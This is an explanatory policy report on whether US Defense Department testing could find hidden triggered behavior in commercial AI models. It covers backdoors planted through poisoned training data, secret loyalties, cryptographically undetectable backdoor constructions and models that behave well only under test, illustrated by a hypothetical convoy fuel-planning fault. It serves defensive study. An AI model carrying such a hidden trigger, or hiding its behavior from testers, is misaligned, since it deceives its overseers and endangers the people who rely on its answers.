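# Defense Department testing of AI models for behavior that appears only under rare triggers

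## The behavior in question and the offices that would have to find it

The US Defense Department buys general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, from commercial companies for its staff to use. Its formal process for measuring whether a system works, before and after it enters service, is called test and evaluation (T&E). Some faults are hard to find this way because they appear only under a rare condition. A model may answer all of the testers' prompts well but answer badly on one they didn't think of.

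Suppose a logistics staff uses a model to plan resupply convoys. Testers gave it thousands of planning problems, and its fuel estimates were sound on all of them. In the field its estimates are also sound, except when the prompt names the 940th Transport Group (a fictional unit), when they run about eight percent low. These answers read as fluently as the others, and a busy planner could make an error of that size unaided. No single officer sees enough convoys from enough units to notice that only one unit keeps running short.

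The low estimate is a conditional behavior, which is something a model does only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Here the trigger is a unit's name, but it could also be a date, a topic, a user, a setting, or a combination of these.

Faults that appear without a trigger are much easier for testers to find. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect ordinary benchmarks to expose a model that someone has made generally worse at its work, and standard evaluations to expose a steady political slant. If the planning model's figures had been eight percent low for every unit, testers would probably have noticed on the first afternoon.

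### How a condition gets into a model

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and guesses what text should follow. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine its guesses. In training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares its guesses with the words that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that later guesses are more accurate. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to make the model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do a special job.

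Nobody writes the resulting behavior down as rules, as programmers do with ordinary software. A programmer who wanted a planning tool to shortchange one unit would have to write code to do it, and a reviewer who searched the code for "940th" would have a fair chance of finding it. In a trained model, the same rule would exist only as small shifts in a great many weights, none of them labeled. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who slips doctored examples into the training data can change the model's output without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system.

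The planning model's fault could be an accident that nobody knows about. Perhaps the 940th appears in the training text only a handful of times, always in old documents about a lighter truck, and the model has learned to associate the unit with that truck's fuel consumption. Testers have an advantage with accidental faults because no one has tried to hide them. The model may well also produce bad estimates for a sister unit or an older name for the same unit, so a tester who tries either one might find part of the fault.

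The behavior could also be a backdoor, a conditional behavior that someone planted on purpose and whose trigger they know. That person might work for the developer, or might be an outsider who posts text where the developer's data collection will pick it up. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to plant a backdoor, and name nation-states, insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents as parties that might use it.

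A backdoor can be harder for testers to find than an accidental flaw because its maker can choose a trigger that the tests are likely to miss. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives who poison a coding model so that it writes exploitable bugs only when the surrounding code looks American. An American developer's own tests could easily meet that condition, and a backdoor that activates too often is likely to be noticed. They therefore describe a version that requires a second trigger at the same time, such as a company's name or a government-related string that does not occur in the developer's lab. Ordinary testing would probably miss the trigger in the convoy case too, since an engineer at a software company has little reason to type the name of an Army transport group.

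The remaining possibility is a secret loyalty, a planted and concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. It may have a fixed trigger but does not need one. Suppose training has biased the planning model toward a rival state, and no specific word triggers the bias. The model gives the 940th low estimates because the rest of the prompt shows that the 940th supplies a front the rival cares about. A month later, the same disposition leads the model to underrate the rival's forces in an intelligence summary. Searching for a trigger phrase makes sense when testing for a backdoor, but a secret loyalty may not have one, so a tester would have to notice a pattern across many answers that are each defensible alone.

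Banerjee and Aarne considered basic backdoors already technically feasible, but not secret loyalties in their full form. They wrote that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though models might acquire these in the near future.

How much a tester can find also depends on how much of the model the tester can see. In black-box testing, the tester can only enter prompts and read the outputs. In white-box testing, the tester can also examine the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. A black-box tester would find the convoy fault only by happening to name the 940th and then checking the answer against a reference or against answers for other units. A white-box tester might find traces of the fault without knowing the trigger. That requires access to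 the weights, which most commercial developers do not share, and a method with a tolerable false-positive rate, the share of clean models or clean inputs that it wrongly flags.

### What the Department is buying

The most widely used product is GenAI.mil, a portal that the Department launched in December 2025 to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. (The Department has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, though formally changing its name requires an act of Congress.) Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

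Anthropic's Claude was also due to join but did not. The company insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use for any purpose its leaders consider lawful. Early in 2026, the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products off national security systems. Anthropic sued, and Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the Department's actions were "illegal and baseless."

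In the portal's first five months, more than 1.3 million people generated tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents (models set up to carry out tasks with some independence), according to Pentagon figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). By the start of July, the portal had close to 1.7 million users, Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

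These figures matter because testers draw their cases from a system's operating conditions, the range and frequency of inputs they expect it to receive. Engineers can list most of what a radar will face, but nobody can list in advance everything GenAI.mil's users will enter. They use it to plan logistics, draft policy, fill out travel forms and build agents with instructions of their own, and their inputs presumably include the name of nearly every unit in the armed forces.

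Each model on the portal has cleared Impact Level 5, the Department's highest authorization for cloud environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. ChatGPT received approval after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). An Impact Level describes how well a hosting environment protects data, and even a perfectly secure environment could host a model with a backdoor.

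The most advanced general-purpose models, called frontier models, are also moving onto classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for environments at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified data up to top secret, with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not determine how many of them already had full authorization to operate there.

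Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, defended the long roster, saying that relying on any one partner is irresponsible and that the roster includes both open-source and proprietary models. Testers have more models to examine as a result. They can inspect the weights of the open models freely, but need the developer's permission for the closed ones. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that having several models also lets users compare their answers directly. A planner who asked two vendors' models about the same convoy might well notice the missing fuel.

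Maven began in 2017 as a project to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. It is now the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. The Department plans to embed AI agents in systems like this. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person reads it before any action is taken, but fewer people may see an agent's mistake inside a command system before it leads to action.

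### Who tests and who oversees

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings these models into the Department. It grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Department set up in 2018 under its chief information officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a successor that would report directly to her. The Congressional Research Service recounts this history in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The new office also absorbed the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer, Maven, and the data platform Advana. It reached full operating capability in 2022, according to DefenseScoop.

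In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, placing it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the post Michael holds. The Congressional Research Service called this an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had made AI more prominent and freed the office to work faster.

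Under Secretary Michael's organization also includes the office that oversees developmental testing and, under changes described in USD(R&E)'s *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, the Test Resource Management Center. One official is therefore responsible both for getting AI into use quickly and for much of the oversight and resources for testing it.

The CDAO has a similar double task. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described the arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. The CDAO has primary policy oversight of AI development and deployment. CDAO officials told GAO that its Responsible AI Division was responsible for speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, T&E and monitoring, while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. The CDAO issues guidance, and the Department's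 components (the military services and defense agencies) carry it out. The components reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, and that its existing programs would continue uninterrupted. A September executive order had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, pointed out that the order changes no existing AI regulation and marks no technical milestone. She also found that the office's redesigned website names only its head and his deputy, so outsiders can no longer use it to identify other senior officials there.

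The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is outside Michael's chain of command. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun failed its tests. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) protesting recent cuts to the office's staff.

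Operational testing, which DOT&E oversees, has realistic users operate a system in realistic conditions to determine whether it works in its mission. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system and measures it against technical specifications. A developmental test of the convoy planner might compare its estimates with reference tables. An operational test would have a logistics staff plan an exercise with it, and would be more likely to expose the fault, provided the 940th took part.

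DOT&E mainly oversees such tests. The services conduct them through their own agencies, including the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Air Force's operational test center and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. DOT&E reviews and approves the master plans for testing and confirms that the planned tests took place, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E approved 24 master plans or test strategies and rejected one, approved 65 individual test plans and published 47 reports, according to its *Executive Summary*.

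The office for Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, under Michael, oversees the earlier stage of testing. The office concedes in USD(R&E)'s page on AI, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

DOT&E and the under secretary oversee testing only for the programs on a list they publish jointly, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Oversight List*. DOT&E's part of the list held 237 programs in 2021, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025, when the Department cut the office's staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). (POGO gives the drop as 251 to 152; DOT&E revises the list often, so counts may vary with the date.) Employees told GAO that some of the removed programs had ended or merged and that DOT&E had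 decided others no longer needed oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The gaps in oversight are largest among the Department's fastest-moving programs. The Department runs roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a 
streamlined route for prototyping and fielding new technology, and DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of them in February 2026. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require DOT&E oversight of middle-tier and classified programs.

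Commercial models fit poorly into this scheme because the list is organized by acquisition program. Maven is becoming a formal program under an order from the Department's leadership, but GenAI.mil is a portal whose models change, and one vendor's model can be used in many programs at once. Listing those programs does not by itself create a separate entry for Gemini or Grok. The public also cannot check whether GenAI.mil is on the current list. POGO found that by August 2026 DOT&E's publications page linked only to a version that requires a government access card. If GenAI.mil is not listed, the search for triggers in its models is left to the CDAO, the services that use them and the companies that sell them.

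## What weapons and software testing can prove about rare events

People who test the Department's language models will start from methods that engineers developed for weapons and ordinary software. Each method relies on an assumption about the system under test, and most of these assumptions are false for a language model.

### The inherited methods

The most direct method is to test a system on a sample of the work it will do. Testers forecast how often each kind of task will come up, draw test cases in about those proportions, and use the failure rate in the test to estimate the failure rate in service. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the forecast. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs operational tests, accordingly calls for trained operators, realistic threats and scenarios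 taken from real mission plans.

Firing a missile is expensive, so weapons testers often choose their shots by statistical design of experiments. They pick the factors most likely to matter, such as range, altitude and weather, and vary several at once in planned combinations. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 16 are enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each two-factor interaction, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Testers can then fit a curve to the results and predict performance at untested ranges, since a missile that flies well at 10 and 12 kilometers will almost certainly fly well at 11.

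In a reliability demonstration, testers set the number of trials and the pass mark in advance. To show with 95 percent confidence that an artillery fuze works at least 95 percent of the time, they can fire 59 and accept the design if all 59 go off. The result holds only if the trials are independent and the test conditions match those in the field.

Software testers also run regression tests after each change, repeating old cases to see whether anything has broken. These tests catch a new fault only if it affects an old case. Testers can also use the program's code, with coverage tools that record the lines and branches the tests have run. In ordinary software, separate behaviors have separate code. If the convoy planner were written that way, a rule for the 940th would probably have its own branch, and the coverage report would list that branch as never run.

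Combinatorial testing suits programs with many settings. Ten settings with four options each make over a million combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair of options from different settings. The method works only if testers can list the settings and each fault depends on only a few of them.

A fuzzing tool runs a program on millions of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Good fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further, so they can reach a hidden branch in steps. Fuzzing needs failures that a machine can recognize. A crash is easy to detect, but a fuel estimate that is eight percent low looks like any other number.

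Finally, another programmer can review the code. This doesn't depend on anyone testing the right input, but it does require logic that a person can follow.

### Randomness is not the main problem

People explaining why AI is hard to test often start by saying that it isn't deterministic. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a test-and-evaluation journal, lists randomness first among the ways machine learning differs from traditional systems. Random starting weights and randomly ordered training data make results hard to reproduce. Chatbots add more randomness when they answer, because they usually choose each word by a weighted random draw.

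Weapons testers have always dealt with chance. Shells from the same gun land in different places, so testers fire many and report a hit probability with a margin of error. They could do the same with a chatbot by asking each question a hundred times. Making the model deterministic wouldn't help much either. Most models have a setting called temperature, and setting it to zero makes them always choose the top-ranked word. A planner with a hidden rule about the 940th would then give the same low estimate every time someone named the unit, but testers would still have to think to name it.

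A more serious problem is that similar inputs may not give similar results. The Department's developmental-test office acknowledges on USD(R&E)'s AI page that machine-learning systems often change chaotically in response to small changes in input. It adds that comprehensive testing of a large system is feasible only when testers can interpolate between test points, and that no theory supports doing so for machine learning. Even if the planner's estimates for the 939th and 941st are perfect, nobody can interpolate between them to predict the 940th.

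Testers also don't know GenAI.mil's operating conditions, and they can't list its settings for combinatorial testing because its only setting is a box that accepts any text.

Testers also cannot read a language model's logic. The model runs largely the same code for every prompt, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so a single question about the weather could achieve nearly full code coverage. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* accordingly calls line, branch and data-flow coverage inadequate for machine learning. It describes DeepXplore, which instead tracks which of a network's artificial neurons the tests have activated. But a hidden rule may not have its own neuron, so high neuron coverage would not rule one out. A fuzzer has no new branches to guide it, and a reviewer can examine only the weights. Mathematical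 proof is also difficult, because nobody designs commercial language models for it. *Design for Validation*, a paper by Johnson and Butler from NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that formal verification is tractable only for systems that engineers have designed with it in mind.

Random sampling survives better than the other methods. It needs neither smooth behavior nor readable logic, only test prompts that resemble the real ones.

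### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the prompts it will meet in service, and testers draw *n* prompts independently from the same stream. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with confidence *C*, testers need enough prompts that a clean record would be unlikely at that rate:

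(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives the zero-failure bound:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For the fuze, ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4, which rounds up to the 59 firings. ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*p*.

Ten thousand clean prompts thus show that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million prompts a day, that leaves room for up to 300 failures a day. The Pentagon's figure of tens of millions of prompts in GenAI.mil's first five months works out to a few hundred thousand a day, which would leave room for up to around a hundred daily failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean prompts, and for one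 failure a year, about 1.1 billion. If one prompt in the test fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

Suppose one real prompt in 100,000 names the 940th. A random sample of 10,000 prompts then has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, while at a million prompts a day, users would send about ten. Someone would also have to notice the error. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and according to the journal article, building a comprehensive one for machine learning is often infeasible. The bound covers only the failures that graders would recognize. If they miss half, the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles.

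The usual goal for a catastrophic failure in a civil airliner is a rate below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing this at 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods can't establish such reliability for life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, would also require excessive testing.

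Another proposal was to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli found the assumption of independence problematic. Comparing the answers of several vendors' models, as Lauren Kahn suggested for GenAI.mil, has the same weakness. Vendors train on much of the same public text, so an old document about the 940th's trucks, or a poisoned web page, could cause the same error in more than one model. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

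Other specialists reached more moderate conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, held that engineers can justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. These positions are compatible. Three errors in 10,000 may be acceptable in a tool that drafts travel forms, and a few days of testing can establish that rate, but the problem becomes harder when even one failure is unacceptable.

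### When someone chooses the trigger

The bound holds only if prompts in service come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An adversary with a backdoor can violate that condition at will by sending the trigger.

Suppose the trigger is a phrase of four tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. A typical model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which makes 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible phrases. If testers ran a million prompts a day, each containing a thousand different four-token phrases, trying every possible phrase would take about 17 million years.

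That calculation rules out trying every phrase, but testers can narrow the search. Most of those phrases are gibberish, and an attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor must choose something they would write. Testers who suspected unit names could try every unit in the Army in a day and find the convoy fault that way. An attacker who can insert the trigger directly, for instance in a document that the model will summarize, can use gibberish instead.

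The attacker can also decide when the trigger appears. In peacetime it might occur in no prompts. Testers could then sample a billion real prompts, find nothing wrong, and correctly conclude that the peacetime failure rate was below three in a billion. If the attacker put the trigger into thousands of documents on the first day of a war, that limit would not apply to wartime prompts.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

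Testers who sample *n* runs learn little about events rarer than about one in *n*. Researchers have tried to learn about rarer events by using more information from each run than whether it passed.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of computer code. They ran more than four billion samples to find the true rates, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, so few that the token would almost never appear in ordinary sampling.

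The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a skewed distribution where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the skew. If the skew made an input a thousand times as likely, each time it produces the rare output counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. To find a useful skew, the program measures how much changing each input token would raise the score of the target output. In effect, it searches for inputs that trigger the behavior, and if it finds none, it estimates the probability as zero.

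Wu and Hilton also tested methods that need no triggering input. One records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into more than four billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the rare output. It treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. It beat ordinary sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling on these models.

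Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the input searches often returned zero for the rarest outputs. They adapted a method that breaks one very rare event into a chain of likelier ones, as a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method works on the model's activations, moving gradually toward those that would produce the target output. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, and it could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Testers worried about sabotage would presumably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

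These methods are far from ready to test a chatbot. They deal with a single output token, which the tester must name in advance, and Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently. Wu and Hilton suggest that testers might one day catch a model that behaves well only during tests if they draw from a range of inputs broad enough to give anything the model could meet in service some small probability. But if testers drew tokens uniformly, a particular four-token phrase would have a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ of appearing at a given position, almost ten orders of magnitude below the probability of the rarest outputs in the experiments.

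In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-size commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the probability that a prompt would elicit a bad response, even when the response they got was fine. Most prompts have a tiny probability and a few have a larger one, so the highest probability in a large collection of prompts tends to exceed the highest in a small one. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests how this maximum should grow with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues converted each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts.

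For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behavior one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 elicits it one time in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from six to four. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should elicit the behavior about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. Testers who had never seen the behavior would have good reason to expect it after release.

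Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on prompts seeking instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, simulating deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the tests. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all their forecasts for the worst single prompt, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

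Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that no adversary adapts to the model. The forecast also works only if behavior worsens gradually, so that merely bad prompts give warning of worse ones. Many accidental faults probably fit this pattern. If the planner's estimates are a little low for every unit with old trucks, its errors on common units could warn testers about the 940th. A carefully made backdoor might leave behavior normal on every prompt without the trigger, and a line through the ten highest scores would then contain no information about it.

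### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors evade every practical test, including tests not yet invented. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

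One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a matching public key. The company adds a signature checker to the loan model. The checker treats part of every application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it will be for practically every honest applicant, the original model decides. If it is valid, the checker overrides the model and approves the loan. A black-box tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model.

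This works on any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. It requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, so a white-box tester might notice it among the weights, but still could not find an input that sets it off.

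Their other main construction hides the backdoor from white-box testers too. It applies to a simple type of network called random Fourier features. The first layer multiplies the input by fixed random weights and passes each result through a cosine. Training then sets how much each cosine counts toward a final yes or no. The attacker changes only how the random weights are drawn, giving them a faint regularity along a secret direction. Adding a secret key to the input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so flips the final answer.

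To distinguish these weights from weights without a backdoor, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have shown that it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on these lattice problems. No one has proved that they are hard, but if they are, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data.

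People often read too much into these results, which show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The white-box results cover networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, which have little in common with Gemini or Grok. They also require an attacker who controls the training, or at least its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought undetectability was unlikely for an attacker who can only add poisoned text to the training data, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of such attacks. In the cosine construction, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

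Later researchers have removed some of these limits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any kind and sketches a version for language models. Both require the developer to obfuscate the finished model, scrambling it so that nobody can understand how it works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that such obfuscation is far from practical and that honest models must be obfuscated too. A vendor that delivered an obfuscated model today would attract suspicion just for doing so.

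Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for networks with many layers that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell from a network without one. The backdoor's owner can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, along with limits on the later layers and on the inputs. Commercial language models train their first layer with the rest, so the proof does not cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the cosine construction from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended white-box undetectability to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, under a different assumption about what is hard to compute.

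The cosine construction is also easy to program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with standard scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Collins lists a National Security Agency address, and most of the other coauthors are at Old Dominion University. Their backdoored model was right 68.8 percent of the time on ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean model. The real key flipped 87 percent of the backdoored model's answers, and more than 99 percent after they adjusted a parameter. A random key flipped about half, no better than chance. None of six statistical tests on the weights and outputs flagged the model.

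The six tests are weaker evidence than the proof. Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of clean models and got no alarms, which shows that false alarms are rare. But they did not try the tests on a crude backdoor that ought to be detectable, so the tests may not catch even that. The networks were also very small, with at most 128 input dimensions, and Collins and colleagues do not argue that the underlying problem is hard at that size. They do point out that the proof does not rule out catching an attacker through input logs. Someone who uses the backdoor repeatedly adds the same key to each input, and anyone who keeps logs might notice the pattern.

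Watching inputs as they arrive is a promising approach more generally. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed if the backdoor changes the model's answers on a small enough share of inputs. The defender learns from random examples how the model normally behaves, predicts its answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the real answer. A rarer trigger contaminates fewer of these examples. With realistic computing power, this works for models simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient defense works for every possible program. The proof also requires the trigger to be chosen at random, whereas in the convoy case the attacker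 chooses it. Christiano and colleagues note that if the attacker could choose the trigger, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers correctly except on some unknown 15 percent of inputs. To add two numbers, the user picks a random third number, adds it to one of them and subtracts it from the other, then has the program add the results. The random number cancels out, and each step looks like a random problem that the program probably gets right. After several repetitions, the majority answer is almost certainly correct, even if the program gets the original question wrong.

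The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly straight-line relation between input and output. Fuel consumption may fit such a pattern closely enough, because a convoy's total is roughly the sum of its trucks' needs. A planner could ask the model about random groups of trucks, without naming the unit, and add up the answers. Most of what GenAI.mil's users request, such as policy drafts and intelligence summaries, follows no such pattern.

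### Logic bombs and hardware Trojans

Security engineers have dealt with hidden triggers before in logic bombs, which are pieces of code that do damage when some condition is met, often a date. In 1996 a dismissed network administrator at Omega Engineering, which made instruments for customers including NASA and the Navy, left behind a few lines of code that deleted the company's manufacturing software three weeks later. Tests before that date would have found nothing unless someone had set the clock forward. A programmer who read those lines would have understood them at once, which is why companies that fear sabotage have a second programmer review every change.

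Code review can also miss a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture how to rig a compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions a machine runs. The rigged compiler would insert a backdoor into the login program and copy the rigging into new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code of either program.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, showed how these problems combine. In 2024 an attacker who had spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The backdoor ran only commands carrying the attacker's digital signature, so no outsider could have triggered it by trying inputs, as in the loan example. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins were taking half a second too long, and within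 days Linux distributors had withdrawn the affected versions. Freund had source code and an earlier version to compare against, whereas testers of a commercial language model usually have neither the weights nor a copy they know to be clean.

A hardware Trojan is extra circuitry that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. It might activate only on one particular 64-bit value, out of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and then disable the chip or leak a key. That is about three times the number of possible four-token phrases. Chip testers can't try every value either, so they look for physical traces, such as slight differences in power use or timing between a suspect chip and one they trust. They also grind down a few samples layer by layer and compare the circuits with the original design. Language models have no equivalent of the original design, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that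 there is no standard description of what clean weights look like. Researchers have still developed detectors that search weights and activations for traces of a backdoor, with mixed results.

No inspection of finished chips was fully reliable, so the Department also tried to control where chips came from. Its Trusted Foundry program, which began in the 2000s, accredits manufacturers and tracks sensitive chips through design, fabrication and packaging. The equivalent for a language model would be a record of its training data, the code that trained it, and everyone who could have altered either. Such records could expose tampering that no test would find, if the vendor kept them and let the Department inspect them. They would need to be very thorough, because in the cosine construction neither the training data nor the training program is altered, and the records would have to show where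 the random numbers came from.

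## What the Department's rules and the law require testers to do

No known method guarantees that testers will find a hidden trigger, so it matters how thoroughly the rules require them to search. The Department can't set aside statutes on its own. Its instructions and manuals bind its staff, but it can change or waive them, and its guidebooks are only advice. In these texts, "must" and "shall" create duties, while "should" and "may" leave testers free to do something else.

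Neither the Department's main manual on operational testing of AI nor the three most relevant sections of the latest defense act mention backdoors or hidden triggers. Some of them cover broader problems that include backdoors, such as data poisoning and model tampering.

### The manual for operational testing

The most detailed duties are in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which DOT&E approved in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Department acquires and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled. A program that picks out tanks in drone video usually learns this way. The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI." DOT&E planned to add these once procedures for testing them matured.

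Generative AI, which includes every chatbot on GenAI.mil, means models that produce text, images or other content. The Department's most detailed rules for testing AI in realistic conditions therefore don't cover its most widely used AI. That was still true in July 2026, when *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's public list of manuals, showed no changes to the manual that contains those rules.

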